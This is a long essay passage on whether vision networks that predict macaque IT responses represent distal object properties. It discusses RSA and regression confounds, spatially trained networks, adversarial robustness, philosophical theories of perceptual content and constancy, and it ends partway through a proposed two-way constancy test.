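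McNeal and Ratan Murty argue that the stability of adversarially trained networks makes them better models of the brain. Monkey recordings by Prince and colleagues provide some evidence for this in face areas, where changes to facial contours drove neurons more reliably than changes to texture. But the recordings do not show that models should be as insensitive as possible, since a model less sensitive than the real neurons would also be wrong.

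### Equal scores and different tuning

Adversarial training can bring a network's tuning closer to that of neurons without changing its prediction score. This can happen because the score depends mostly on features that vary a lot across photographs, while the training mainly changes how the network responds to small differences that photographs rarely isolate. Two encoding models can therefore agree on thousands of photographs and still predict opposite effects when researchers alter one of the photographs.

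This could also explain why adversarially trained networks show no gain in decision variable correlation. That measure also uses ordinary pictures, so it may miss an improvement in how a network responds to small changes to each picture.

Good control doesn't show that a model has captured all of a neuron's tuning either. Suppose a neuron has weights of 1 and 5 on two features with variances of 1 and 0.0001, and a model has learned weights of 1 and 0. The model explains more than 99 percent of the variance, and a step along its weights changes the neuron's response exactly as predicted. But the model misses the second feature, to which the neuron is most sensitive, and images made from that model will never reveal this. Researchers could find such a feature only by testing changes that the model predicts will have no effect, for example by using images made from many other networks.

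## What IT encodes about objects and what predictive networks share with it

Face contours drive neurons in macaque IT more reliably than hair does, but a contour in a photograph is still a feature of the image. To test whether IT also encodes properties of the objects themselves, experimenters have to vary an object's pose, shape or surface separately from the image features that usually accompany them. The results affect how to interpret a network's IT score, because the score could reflect shared information about objects or only about images.

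### Position, size and pose in IT

Neuroscientists traditionally thought that the ventral stream identified objects and a separate pathway located them. *Vision CNNs trained to estimate spatial latents learned similar ventral-stream-aligned representations* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier work that casts doubt on this division, including a 2016 study by Hong and colleagues. Hong's team used pictures of 64 objects pasted onto backgrounds, like those in the standard IT test, and measured how well weighted sums of macaque neural responses could estimate each object's position, size and angle.

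IT gave better estimates than V4 or a simulated V1 for every property, including position, even though V1 neurons have much smaller receptive fields. A V1 neuron responds to an edge in one place whether the edge belongs to the object or the background. Locating the object also requires knowing which edges belong to it, and that information is easier to read out from IT.

However, Hong's team measured each object's position and size within the picture, with size in degrees of visual angle. An object 1 metre long and 10 metres away covers about 5.7 degrees, as does one half as long at half the distance. The pasted backgrounds gave no reliable clue to distance, so the results do not show that IT encodes an object's real size.

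Pose is better evidence because different shapes can have the same outline when seen at different angles, as a tilted penny and an oval disc seen face-on can. But the researchers split the images, not the objects, into fitting and test sets. A decoder could therefore have learned how each of the 64 objects looks from various angles without learning a general way to separate shape from pose.

Jagadeesh, Xiao and Livingstone (2024), in *Assessing equivariance in visual neural representations*, describe a theory of equivariant coding, in which the same rotation changes the neural response in the same predictable way for every object. Suppose turning a chair by 30 degrees changes the responses of two neurons by 2 and −1. If turning a car by the same angle changes them by the same amounts, a decoder that has learned about rotation from chairs will also work for cars. The team designed a test for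 equivariance using 3D objects rendered from viewpoints all around them.

There is less evidence about surfaces and lighting. *Unsupervised learning of invariant object representation in primate visual cortex* (Li, 2011) describes object vision as largely tolerant of changes in illumination, position, size and pose. Tolerance alone does not show that the visual system represents the surface, since a neuron that responds only to an outline would also tolerate a change of light. Nishio and colleagues (2014) provide more direct evidence, reporting that IT populations encode the parameters of perceived gloss.

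Decoding a property from IT does not show that the animal uses IT to judge it. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2022), in *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*, point out that later brain areas may not use a signal that researchers can decode. The lesion experiments that tie IT to behaviour tested whether monkeys could tell objects apart, not whether they could judge an object's angle. Hong's team did find that IT predicted the pattern of human performance across properties better than earlier areas did. This correlation is what one would expect if people's judgments depend on an area like IT, but it does not show that they do.

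### Texture in high-level visual cortex

IT might also carry information about which features an image contains but little about how they are arranged. Jagadeesh and Gardner tested this in people in 2022, using synthesised images that had the same complex features as a photograph of an object, but in scrambled positions. People could easily pick out the real object from among these images.

The researchers then tried to make the same choice from brain scans of areas that respond to particular categories, but could not. If an area's response depends only on which features are present, a dog and two scrambled images with the same eyes, legs and patches of fur produce similar responses, so the dog does not stand out as the odd one. Networks trained on ImageNet and a model of macaque IT failed in the same way. Noise in the scans does not explain the failure, because the same scans predicted how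 well people sorted images into categories.

When Jagadeesh and Gardner fitted a separate readout for each image, the responses distinguished the natural arrangement better, so they contained information that a simple comparison of response patterns did not reveal. The researchers concluded that these areas provide a set of texture-like features from which the brain can learn to recognise objects.

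*Texture bias in primate ventral visual cortex* reports a similar result from recordings in macaque IT. The researchers made new objects whose shape, texture and pose varied independently. IT neurons were reliably tuned to both shape and texture, but texture was easier to decode. In a simulated matching task, IT responses grouped images by texture rather than shape, about as strongly as networks did.

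Networks are often criticized for relying on texture more than people do. This result weakens that criticism, because the same reliance may make networks more like IT. The study suggests that later processing, perhaps outside IT, is needed to explain why human perception depends so much on shape.

Monkeys may not perceive objects exactly as people do. According to *Revisiting shape versus texture bias in primate vision*, macaques recognised shapes with an accuracy of 0.80 to 0.89 when texture and shape did not conflict. Accuracy fell to 0.14 for elephant shapes with the texture of a chair. Other combinations had smaller effects, so the animals did not simply follow texture. But if texture affects what a macaque reports, later areas may not correct a texture bias in its IT.

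IT is still less texture-like than the areas before it. *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds* compared two image generators guided by the responses of neurons along the ventral stream. One tended to produce textures and the other objects, and the balance gradually shifted towards the object generator in later areas. The generators also differ in design and training, so the contrast between them may involve more than textures and objects.

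### Networks trained on distance and pose

Most networks compared with IT learned to name categories. Xie's team asked whether a network trained on spatial properties would predict the ventral stream as well. They used a 3D graphics program to make 1.3 million images, each showing one of 548 object models from 117 categories against a random background. The program recorded each object's distance, horizontal and vertical position, and rotation. They trained separate copies of ResNet50 to estimate different properties from the same images.

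The table shows the networks' scores on Brain-Score's public tests. The neural average covers V1, V2, V4 and IT, and the behavioural test compares the networks with primates on categorisation.

| Training task | Values to estimate | IT | Neural average | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.246 | 0.238 | 0.020 |
| Distance | 1 | 0.472 | 0.399 | 0.107 |
| Position | 2 | 0.480 | 0.405 | 0.072 |
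| Rotation | 6 | 0.460 | 0.403 | 0.171 |
| All three | 9 | 0.491 | 0.405 | 0.143 |
| Category | 117 | 0.501 | 0.412 | 0.440 |
| ImageNet category | 1,000 | 0.557 | 0.430 | 0.416 |

(Rotation has six values because the network estimates the sine and cosine of three angles.)

A network trained only to estimate distance reached an IT score of 0.472, compared with 0.501 for one trained to recognize categories from the same images. Untrained networks scored 0.246, so distance training produced 89 percent of the gain that category training did. A good IT score is therefore no evidence that a network, or the ventral stream, developed to name objects.

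The distance task does not support the conclusion that networks predict IT because they encode distal properties. The graphics program scaled every object so that its longest side was the same length. An object that looked half as large was therefore usually about twice as far away, apart from the effects of its orientation. The network could estimate distance largely from visual angle, a proximal feature, and never had to tell a small nearby object from a large distant one.

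The networks also learned more than their training task required. Xie's team trained networks on distance, position or rotation, using images from either one category or all 117. Category was easier to decode from the middle layers of the networks that had seen all the categories, although they were not trained to name them. Similarly, when the objects' positions had varied in training, networks trained on categories carried more information about position in their middle layers but less in their last two. A category network can discard position before its output, while the earlier layers that predict brain activity still contain it.

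The team also used centered kernel alignment, a relative of RSA, to compare the networks with one another. Whatever their task, the networks were very similar in their early and middle layers and diverged in the last few. Most of the layers that best predicted brain responses came before this divergence, so the neural tests mostly compared the networks where they were most alike.

The two kinds of training do give different results on other recordings. On five non-public IT benchmarks, ResNet-18 versions of the spatial networks did significantly worse than category networks on two and better on one. Xie and colleagues point out that the photographs in these three benchmarks were unlike the computer-made training images, which may explain some of the difference.

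### When different features give the same score

Similar IT scores can also arise when two systems encode different features that vary together in the test images. Dujmović's team give the example of one system that responds only to how surfaces reflect light and another that responds only to shape. Balloons and light bulbs are similar in both reflectance and shape, and dogs differ from them in both. RSA could therefore give the two systems a high similarity score even though they encode different features.

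Suppose balloons, light bulbs, cats and dogs score 1, 2, 7 and 9 on a scale of shape, from compact to spread out, and 1, 3, 9 and 10 on a scale of texture, from smooth to furry. The table shows how much each pair differs for a system that encodes only shape and for one that encodes only texture.

| Pair | Difference in shape | Difference in texture |
|---|---|---|
| Balloon and light bulb | 1 | 2 |
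| Cat and dog | 2 | 1 |
| Light bulb and cat | 5 | 6 |
| Balloon and cat | 6 | 8 |
| Light bulb and dog | 7 | 7 |
| Balloon and dog | 8 | 9 |

The RSA score, which is the rank correlation between the two columns, is 0.89. Regression doesn't reveal the difference any better, because a network that encodes only shape would predict the responses of a neuron that responds only to texture with a correlation of 0.99.

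Now suppose the same two systems are tested on images of a smooth balloon, a furry balloon, a smooth dog and a furry dog, with shape values of 1 or 9 and texture values of 1 or 10. The RSA score falls to −0.5, because two images with the same shape always differ in texture. The regression score falls to 0, because shape and texture are no longer correlated.

Dujmović's team showed that this can happen with real recordings. They added a small patch to each picture from the standard IT test. The patch's position depended on the picture's category, and categories with similar IT responses had patches close together. Networks trained on these pictures learned to rely entirely on the patch. Without it, their accuracy was close to chance.

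With the patch present, these networks matched macaque IT under RSA as well as a network trained on ImageNet and the original pictures did. The score was significantly lower when the patch positions were unrelated to the IT responses. All the patch networks also scored low on pictures without patches.

The experimenters had used the IT data to place the patches, and the monkeys had never seen them. A natural texture or background is unlikely to match IT so closely by chance. The team therefore ran another test with scans of human IT, placing a single pixel using only the hierarchy of categories. Pixels for animate things were closer to one another than to those for inanimate things, for example, and pixels for faces were close together within the animate group. Networks that relied on this pixel matched human IT as well as a network trained on ordinary pictures did.

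This is more troubling because many real features follow the same hierarchy. Cats and dogs are more alike in shape, colour and texture than either is to an aeroplane. But Dujmović and colleagues say their experiments cannot show whether such features account for the scores in earlier studies. Finding out would require identifying the features and testing them separately.

RSA can also miss features that two networks share. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) compared small networks trained to report two features of varying difficulty. The RSA scores depended on more than how many features two networks had both learned, because some features account for more of a network's activity than others. A network could therefore encode an object's shape well and still have an RSA score that mostly reflects texture.

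### What the shared dimensions contain

Mahner and colleagues compared 162 networks and found that the dimensions the networks share predict macaque IT better than the other dimensions do. To find out what the shared dimensions encode, they showed people the 64 photographs that ranked highest on each of 1,059 representative dimensions. For each set, people judged whether the photographs shared a kind of object or concept, a visual appearance, both, or neither.

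They could not interpret 78 percent of the least shared dimensions, compared with 4 percent of the most shared ones. In 80 percent of the most shared dimensions, they saw a common kind of object or concept, sometimes with a common appearance. Dimensions with only a common appearance were about equally frequent at every level of sharing.

The team also calculated how much of the variation in each dimension lay between categories:

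category consistency = variation between categories / total variation

If two photographs of apples have the values 0.8 and 0.6 and two of dogs have 0.2 and 0, the category averages are 0.7 and 0.1. The consistency is 0.9 because differences between categories make up 90 percent of the variation. They made up about 78 percent in the most shared tenth of the dimensions and about 29 percent in the least shared tenth.

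The shared dimensions thus concern kinds of objects more than the remaining dimensions do, but this does not mean they encode distal properties. If a dimension responds to fur, its highest-ranking photographs will all show animals, and people will say the photographs share a concept. The dimension's values will also differ much more between categories than within them.

The consistency measure also groups some distal properties, such as pose, with image features. Suppose a dimension has the value 0.8 for every object seen from the front and 0.2 for every object seen from the side. It tracks pose perfectly, but if half the photographs in each category show each view, its category consistency is 0. Mahner and colleagues group viewpoint with texture and colour as sources of variation within categories, so their results leave open whether networks share information about pose.

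Sharing also remained linked to predictions of brain activity and behaviour after the researchers controlled for category consistency. So the shared dimensions must have something in common with the brain besides grouping photographs by category. The study does not identify this property, which could belong to objects or to images.

Another comparison by Mahner's team seems to conflict with Xie's results. Among 25 copies of ResNet50 trained on different visual tasks, those trained to classify objects or scenes had the most widely shared dimensions, followed by those trained on 3D tasks and then those trained on 2D image tasks. In Xie's experiments, networks trained on spatial tasks predicted IT almost as well as those trained on categories. The choice of layer may explain the difference. Mahner's team used the layer just before the output for their main analysis, and Xie's networks differed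 most in their last layers.

### Images that separate objects from image features

For reflectance and luminance, the simplest set that varies the two independently has four images, here using the white and grey paper from the earlier example:

| Paper | Reflectance | Light falling on it | Luminance |
|---|---|---|---|
| White, in shade | 0.8 | 100 | 80 |
| White, in sun | 0.8 | 400 | 320 |
| Grey, in shade | 0.2 | 100 | 20 |
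| Grey, in sun | 0.2 | 400 | 80 |

A neuron that encodes reflectance responds equally to white paper in sun and white paper in shade, while one that encodes luminance responds equally to white paper in shade and grey paper in sun if both send the same amount of light to the eye. The test pictures must also show some of the surroundings as a clue to the lighting. To test for size, experimenters could show small and large objects at several distances in scenes with good depth cues.

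Researchers have already built similar sets for shape. The macaque study of texture bias varied shape, texture and pose independently. *Modeling shape-from-motion processing in the primate dorsoventral visual pathways* used 2,520 short videos of abstract 3D objects rotating through 50 degrees. The object and the background had the same kind of high-contrast texture, which hid the object until it moved. People could match the shapes almost perfectly even when the textures differed. If a neuron responds the same way to one shape across the five textures, texture cannot explain the response. The researchers showed these videos while recording from three parts of macaque IT.

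A study of human judgments shows how much the choice of images matters. In *Perceived face similarity reflects inverse-generative and naturalistic discriminative objectives*, Guo, Schütt and colleagues (2026) trained networks of the same design on six different tasks. One task was to recover the causes of a computer-generated face image, including the face's 3D shape, surface and pose, and the lighting. The researchers compared the networks with 864 people who judged how different the two faces in each pair looked.

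With randomly chosen faces seen from the front, no network predicted the judgments significantly better than any other. Differences appeared when the faces in each pair had different poses, and grew when the researchers chose pairs on which the networks disagreed. The best two networks were then one that recovered the causes of the image and one that had only learned to compress and reproduce photographs of faces. With more realistic faces, a network trained to identify people did best. These results therefore do not establish that people's judgments depend on recovering the causes of the image.

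The standard Brain-Score benchmarks for V1 and IT do not separate distal from proximal properties in this way. The V1 images show no objects. The IT images vary position, size and pose independently of category, but each object always has the same surface, so shape and texture do not vary independently. The IT benchmark also does not vary reflectance independently of lighting, or real size independently of distance.

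Bracci2019, one of the non-public benchmarks that Xie's team used, does separate appearance from category. It is based on scans of people looking at animals, ordinary objects and objects that look like animals, such as a cow-shaped mug. This was the benchmark on which the spatial networks beat the category networks, possibly because category training teaches a network to separate the mug from the cow, while human visual cortex responds similarly to both. But the mug shares both its 3D shape and its outline in the picture with a cow, so even this benchmark cannot show whether the cortex, or a network that predicts it, encodes an object's 3D shape or only its image.

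## Whether a match to the brain shows that a network represents objects

A high IT score suggests a simple argument that a network represents objects and not just features of images:

1. A layer of the network matches IT.
2. IT represents distal properties of objects, such as their shape.
3. Systems that match in this way have the same content, which means that they represent the same things.
4. So the layer represents distal properties of objects.

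The argument works only if "match" means the same thing in the first and third premises. The first premise is true of a fairly loose match, measured by regression or RSA, but the third is plausible only if the match is close.

### What the first two premises establish

The best networks predict about 50 percent of the explainable variance in IT. Suppose that 30 percent of a neuron's explainable variance depends on an object's three-dimensional shape, and the other 70 percent on unrelated features of the image. A network that encodes only those other features could then predict up to 70 percent of the explainable variance. Predicting 50 percent therefore doesn't show that a network encodes the object's shape.

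The recordings are another weak point. Lonnqvist and colleagues argue that if the cortex codes objects across a whole population of neurons, there is little guarantee that recording only a small share of those neurons will capture much of the code. A network could match every recorded site and still lack information that IT holds elsewhere.

The second premise has mixed support, since IT carries information about pose but also depends heavily on texture. Better decoding would not be enough to establish it. An object affects an IT neuron only through the image, so the neuron's response r can never carry more information about the object than about the image:

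I(r; image) ≥ I(r; object)

Mutual information, I, is the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. If a neuron represented whatever it carried most information about, it would represent the image rather than the object. In *Informational Theories of Content and Mental Representation*, Artiga and Sebastián call this kind of mistake the wrong distality attribution problem and argue that recent theories based on information alone do not avoid it.

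Frances Egan has questioned whether there is a fact about what neural activity represents. *Decoding cognitive neuroscience*, which defends the idea that content helps to explain behaviour, describes her challenge. In Egan's view, a researcher who describes some activity as representing a face could equally have chosen "two dots above a curved line", which also varies with the activity, and says "face" because readers find it easier to understand. If Egan is right, the second premise is only a convenient description of IT, and a network can be given the same description whenever that is convenient. The argument would then establish very little about the network.

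### Constancy as the source of distal content

Tyler Burge gives a stricter account of what it takes to represent an object. According to a review of his 2010 book *Origins of Objectivity* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Burge separates perception from the mere registration of a stimulus. A perception can be accurate or inaccurate, and psychologists need to mention its accuracy to explain it. Saying that a thermostat represents the temperature, by contrast, would add nothing to a physical explanation of how it works. Olin (2016), in *Burge on Perception and Sensation*, also identifies accuracy conditions as central to the theory.

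Burge holds that perceptual constancies are "certainly sufficient" for perception and conjectures that they are also necessary. On this view, the third premise is false as it stands, because the standard IT pictures do not test for constancy of reflectance or real size, and a network can score well on them without either constancy.

Two other parts of Burge's account complicate the argument. Perceptual systems represent only a few kinds of attribute, such as shape, brightness and colour, and representing something as a piano or a teacup takes further capacities. A network's skill at naming teacups is therefore poor evidence that it perceives. Burge also attributes perceptual states to the whole animal, which uses them to eat, navigate and mate, even though unconscious processes inside the animal produce them. On this view, the monkey perceives an object and IT only contributes. A classifier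 does nothing comparable to these activities, so it might not perceive even if it copied IT's responses exactly. Burge's claim that constancy is sufficient for perception counts against this conclusion, since a network could in principle have constancies without engaging in any such activities.

In 2018, Peter Schulte used constancy to answer the narrower question of why a perceptual state represents an object and not the light or the retinal image between them. As Garson explains in *Do Constancy Mechanisms Save Distal Content?*, Schulte starts from a theory on which a state represents whatever its producing mechanism has the function of responding to. Natural selection determines that function. The standard example is a group of cells in the toad's midbrain that fire when a small, elongated object moves lengthwise. The object is usually a worm, and the toad snaps at it. But toads evolved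 to respond to worms by responding to patterns of light, so the mechanism seems to have both functions, and the theory does not determine whether the cells represent the worm or the light.

Balthazar quotes Schulte's solution. An object 1 centimetre high produces a retinal image 2 degrees high when far from the toad and 32 degrees high when close. The toad's cells respond the same way to both images. The small, elongated object is present every time, while no single retinal pattern is, so the cells' function is to respond to the object.

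Schulte adds two conditions. A state represents its most natural cause, which rules out long lists of alternatives such as "an image 2 degrees high, or 3, or 4". Among equally natural causes, it represents the most immediate one. Suppose that insects turn red when they are rich in potassium, and that toads evolved to catch red insects because they need potassium. The toad's cells then represent a red speck, because the redness is a more immediate cause than the potassium.

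Garson prefers an older proposal by Fred Dretske. Constancy is one way for different signals to produce the same internal state, but there are others. A kangaroo rat might detect a rattlesnake by sight or by sound, and later learn to recognise its smell. Because the rat can always learn new signals, no fixed list of signals gives the content of its snake-detecting state over time, whereas "snake" does. Garson considers Schulte's naturalness condition ad hoc and thinks this argument removes the need for it. Schulte defends the original solution in *Constancy Mechanisms and Distal Content* (2022).

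An image classifier easily meets Dretske's first requirement, since ears, fur or a tail may each raise its score for "dog". But a standard classifier's weights stay fixed after training, so unlike a monkey, it can't learn new signals, and a complete list of the pixel patterns it classifies as "dog" exists in principle.

Schulte's proposal requires constancy and also depends on history. Balthazar describes a species that has a capacity for constancy but has always lived under the same lighting. Each kind of object has therefore always sent the same pattern of light to the eye. Because the pattern was present as reliably as the object, Schulte's proposal cannot show that the species represents the object rather than the pattern.

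If training plays the role in networks that evolution plays in animals, a similar uncertainty applies to the distance networks that Xie and colleagues trained. Visual angle changed almost exactly in step with distance in their training images, so the training history doesn't settle which of the two the networks learned to respond to. Photographs from ImageNet vary much more in lighting and distance, but a texture may still accompany a category reliably enough to leave it uncertain whether a network responds to the texture or the category.

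Balthazar's main objection is that some proximal stimulation is common to all the normal cases even when the lighting varies. For example, the stimulation could be a ratio of luminances. If white paper with a reflectance of 0.8 lies beside grey paper with a reflectance of 0.2, their luminances are 80 and 20 in the shade and 320 and 80 in the sun, so the ratio is 4 both times. A neuron that responds to this ratio will show constancy, although the ratio is a property of the light. Foster and Nascimento showed in 1994 that similar ratios, between the responses of the eye's cone cells to different surfaces, could in principle support colour constancy. Schulte's extra conditions do not answer the objection, because a ratio is not a long list and it is a more immediate cause than reflectance.

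No single ratio stays the same when the surroundings change. Beside black paper with a reflectance of 0.05, the white paper gives a ratio of 16. A visual system that still treats the paper as white must combine several clues, and the only simple thing they have in common is the paper's reflectance. So a test of constancy has to vary the background as well as the light.

### Similarity and shared content

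RSA suggests another way to defend the third premise, because it compares the relations among a system's states rather than the states themselves. Shimon Edelman has argued that states represent shapes because of these relations. On this view, the pattern of activity that represents a square must be closer to the pattern for a rectangle than to the pattern for a circle, though it need not be square itself. In general, the similarities among patterns must mirror the similarities among shapes.

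Edelman suggests a mechanism for this, a set of detectors that each respond most to one reference shape and less to shapes that differ from it. Their combined responses locate a new shape much as distances from several landmarks locate a point on a map. The responses can change somewhat with viewpoint, as long as they change more with shape. For example, a layer meets this condition if its responses to the front and side of a mug differ by 2, while its responses to the front of the mug and the front of a vase differ by 5.

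The theory relates a system to the world, whereas an RSA score relates a network to a brain. To get from one to the other, both links have to be strong. Suppose that distances between shapes have a correlation of a with distances between IT responses, and that the IT distances have a correlation of b with the distances in a network layer. The lowest possible correlation between the shapes and the network is

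ab − √[(1 − a²)(1 − b²)]

If a and b are both 0.7, the lowest possible correlation is −0.02, so the network's distances might be unrelated to shape. If both are 0.9, the correlation must be at least 0.62. If a network matched the brain perfectly, its distances would correlate with shape as strongly as the brain's do, but no network comes near a perfect match.

*The notion of distal similarity is ill defined* (1998) also criticizes Edelman's theory, but for its account of similarity between objects in the world. It argues that the supposed mapping from the world to a description is really a mapping between two descriptions. For instance, whether a penny is more like a dinner plate or a small oval disc depends on whether one describes objects by shape or by size. In practice, experimenters can choose a description in advance and vary objects along its dimensions, but their result will then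 hold only for that description.

Philosophers had already argued about whether similarity can determine content. Paul Churchland proposed that concepts are positions in a space of neural activity, and that people have similar concepts when these positions are close. In 1992, Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore objected that positions can be compared only if both people's spaces have the same dimensions, which stand for properties such as colour or size. Deciding whether two dimensions stand for the same property brings back the problem of sameness of meaning, which similarity was supposed to avoid.

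Laakso and Cottrell (1998), in *How Can I Know What You Think?*, recast the problem for networks with different numbers of units and different connections. They argued that researchers don't need to match the dimensions, because they can compare the distances within each space, much as RSA does. They trained small networks to sort 627 colour samples into red, yellow, green, blue and purple. Each network received the samples in one of four codes. Three codes described how much light a sample reflected at 12 wavelengths, using plain numbers, binary digits or smooth bumps of activity. The fourth gave only the sample's number in the list.

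The distances between internal responses correlated above 0.87 for networks that used the same code. Among the three wavelength codes, they correlated above 0.8, even though the binary inputs correlated at only about 0.6 with the others. Training had therefore made the networks more alike than their inputs were. Churchland called the result a decisive answer to Fodor and Lepore.

Fodor and Lepore (1999), in *All at Sea in Semantic Space*, reply that they had asked how people with different beliefs can have similar concepts, whereas the method addresses how brains with different numbers of neurons can be in similar states. Even if the method showed that two brains were in similar states, it would not show that the states had similar contents. Someone who believes that mental states are physical has to accept that identical brain states have identical contents, but not that similar brain states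 have similar contents.

In one of their examples, two people agree about how hard, dark and heavy rocks are, but only one of them believes that rocks are alive. Their concepts occupy the same position on the three dimensions they share, but it would be odd to say that they have the same concept. In another example, a pattern of activity that makes an animal flee may have no such function if the same neurons belong to a larger brain. Similarly, a network layer may match IT without having the same function, because activity in IT helps a monkey to act on what it sees, while the layer's activity leads to a list of category scores.

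Fodor and Lepore also point out that similarity does not determine what is true. A man in a coma on his deathbed is similar to a dead man, but he is not dead. Likewise, the responses to grey paper in the sun and white paper in the shade may be very similar, but an account of content has to determine whether treating the grey paper as white is a mistake.

The strongest reply for Churchland's side is that Laakso and Cottrell's method compares more than patterns of distances, because it labels each internal state with the sample that caused it. If two systems respond to hundreds of the same things, with the same relations among their responses, they share causes as well as structure, and it is hard to see what else they would need to represent those things alike. Fodor and Lepore answer appeals to causes by arguing that if causal links to the world determine what the dimensions of the space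 mean, such links could determine what "dog" means directly, and similarity would not be needed to explain meaning.

The results from the networks that received only list numbers support Fodor and Lepore on this point. The list was sorted by colour, so a sample's number carried information about its category. Although these networks received no measurement of light, they developed internal distances fairly similar to those of the other networks, with somewhat lower correlations. Their states might represent colours or places in a list, and the correlation is consistent with both. Labelling each state by its cause does not resolve the ambiguity, because every sample had both a colour and a number. A photograph of a dog is ambiguous in the same way, since it presents an object and an image together.

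Churchland's side is still right that shared structure is evidence, because two systems with similar relations among hundreds of states have probably picked up some of the same regularities. But we need other evidence to tell whether those regularities belong to objects or to images.

### Robustness without constancy

VOneNets show that a network can gain robustness from a front end that has no constancy mechanism. Suppose a filter subtracts the light on its right from the light on its left and sits on the border between the white and grey papers. Its response is 80 − 20 = 60 in the shade and 320 − 80 = 240 in the sun, so it quadruples although neither paper has changed. The VOneBlock's filters behave roughly this way, and nothing in the block corrects for the lighting. The block makes a network more robust mostly by adding noise.

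A unit can be very robust even if it measures only a proximal feature, such as the average brightness of the image. If an attacker may change each pixel value by at most 4/255, the average can't change by more than 4/255 either, whichever changes the attacker chooses.

Some front ends do include a simple form of constancy. The simulated retina that Piper and colleagues placed before the VOneBlock expresses each pixel relative to the average brightness of the image. If the white and grey papers each fill half the image, the average is 50 in the shade and 200 in the sun, and dividing by it gives 1.6 for the white paper and 0.4 for the grey in both cases. But a single white sheet half in the sun and half in the shade also gives 1.6 and 0.4. Dividing by the average removes the effect of the overall light level but does not distinguish a shadow from a change of surface.

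A defender of VOneNets can reply that the later layers may learn constancy because of the front end. The front end's noise hides faint local differences, so training should favour larger structures that survive it, such as long contours, which may be a better guide to objects. Much of the gain in robustness comes from training with the noise, so the later layers do learn something different.

However, learning to cope with noise differs from learning to discount the lighting, and there is no direct evidence that VOneNets learn to discount the lighting. The indirect evidence gives little reason to think they do. VOneResNet50 did worse than a plain ResNet50 on pictures with reduced contrast, and people recognised metamers from an AlexNet with a VOneBlock less often than those from an AlexNet with a blurring filter. Neither result tests constancy, though, and noise probably explains the worse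 performance at low contrast. A direct test would train the same network with and without the VOneBlock, then measure how the later layers respond when lighting and reflectance vary separately.

### What adversarial errors show about content

The reverse argument starts from a network's vulnerability to adversarial perturbations. These change the network's response but not the photographed object, so people may conclude that the network tracks only proximal features.

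A system can represent objects and still make mistakes about them, so that conclusion does not follow. A toad's cells also fire at a small strip of cardboard moving past, and the toad may try to eat it, but the cells are still responding to a small, elongated, moving thing in the world. Human constancy also produces errors. In an Ames room, a distorted room built to look rectangular from one spot, people of the same height appear to be different sizes. The illusion arises from the process that turns a flat retinal image into the perception of a solid scene.

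Sensitivity to small image changes also does not by itself show that a network tracks only images rather than objects. Small, carefully chosen changes strongly alter the responses of single sites in monkey IT, yet monkeys perceive objects.

To avoid this result, the argument has to be about whole perceivers. It would then be that a system does not perceive an object if tiny changes to the image change its overall judgement. Burge's account supports this change because it attributes perception to the animal. Lonnqvist and colleagues also call for more comparisons based on behaviour.

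This version of the argument no longer implies that monkeys fail to represent objects, but it depends on evidence that researchers do not yet have. Guo and colleagues did not measure what their monkeys saw. Perturbations can change people's answers too, but only if they are far larger than the ones that fool standard networks. People and networks therefore differ in degree, and nothing in the argument justifies setting the limit of object perception at any particular size of perturbation.

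Adversarial images are more useful for finding out which property causes a response. Balthazar describes the philosopher Karen Neander's test for this. An event causes a response because of property D rather than property Q if the response would have occurred with D but without Q, and not with Q but without D. Cardboard that moves like a worm makes the toad's cells fire, while food that does not look or move like a worm does not. So the cells fire because of the object's shape and movement, not because it is food.

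Like the cardboard, an altered photograph that a network classifies as an ostrich shows that some other feature can produce this answer when there is no ostrich. But that feature might still be distal. If the network normally responds to the texture of feathers, and the perturbation imitates that texture, the network has made a mistake about a surface. If it responds to a pixel pattern wherever the pattern comes from, it is tracking the image. Adversarial images alone can't distinguish these cases, because the attack changes the pixels without changing any real surface.

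### Prediction scores and controlled experiments

*Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision* (Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues, 2022) argues more broadly against inferring mechanisms from prediction scores. Researchers often call deep networks the best models of biological vision because the networks classify photographs most accurately and best predict human errors and brain activity. The paper points out that the datasets behind these claims do not test which features produce the good predictions. Bowers and colleagues want researchers to explain experiments that vary one factor at a time to test a hypothesis, instead of competing for the best predictions. They also argue that networks do badly at explaining the many results psychologists already have from such experiments.

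Their criticism concerns the third premise. Dujmović's team, which included Bowers, added patches to images and showed that a network can match IT while relying on a different feature.

Linsley and Serre (2023), in *Fixing the problems of deep neural networks will require better training data*, accept much of the diagnosis. They find that the gap between human and network strategies is widening as networks become larger and more accurate, and propose closing it with better training data and learning algorithms. Training Linsley's harmonized networks to use the same parts of pictures as people made them better at predicting IT responses, which supports this approach.

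Golan and colleagues replied in the same journal that deep networks are a language for expressing many hypotheses about vision, not a single hypothesis. When one network fails an experiment, researchers can change its training, structure or goal and test the new version. This is a good defence of using networks to study the brain, but it doesn't support the argument from IT scores, because researchers then have to show separately for each network that it represents objects.

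Rosa Cao and Daniel Yamins defend a view that would support the third premise. They argue that a network whose units are not neurons can still describe a brain's mechanism at an abstract level, if its parts correspond to the brain's parts about as well as the parts of one animal's brain correspond to those of another's. They also propose a "contravariance principle", the principle that harder tasks have fewer possible solutions. Two systems that solve a very hard task are then likely to solve it in similar ways, so a similar score would be less of a coincidence.

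The principle is plausible, but it applies only to what a task requires. Naming the objects in photographs does not require a network to tell grey paper in the sun from white paper in the shade. Xie's networks could estimate distance from visual angle, even though the task seems to require distal information. The most accurate ImageNet classifiers predict IT no better than less accurate ones, and may predict it worse, which is hard to explain if better performance forces networks towards the brain's solution. A task that no network could solve without constancy would better support Cao and Yamins's argument.

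### A two-way constancy test

A two-part test can meet Bowers and colleagues' demand for controlled experiments. Experimenters vary the image while keeping a property of the object fixed, and then vary the object while keeping an image feature fixed.

| Property | Same object, different image | Same image feature, different object |
|---|---|---|
| Reflectance | White paper in shade and in sun | White paper in shade and grey paper in sun |
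| Size | A 1-metre ball at 10 and 20 metres | A 1-metre ball at 10 metres and a 2-metre ball at 20 metres |
| Shape | A round plate seen face-on and tilted by 60 degrees | The tilted round plate and an oval plate seen face-on, half as high as it is wide |

Both halves are necessary, because a unit that always has the same value passes the first, and a unit that changes with every detail of the picture passes the second.

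One way to combine them is to let A be the average change in response in the first half and B the average change in the second:

constancy index = (B − A) / (B + A)

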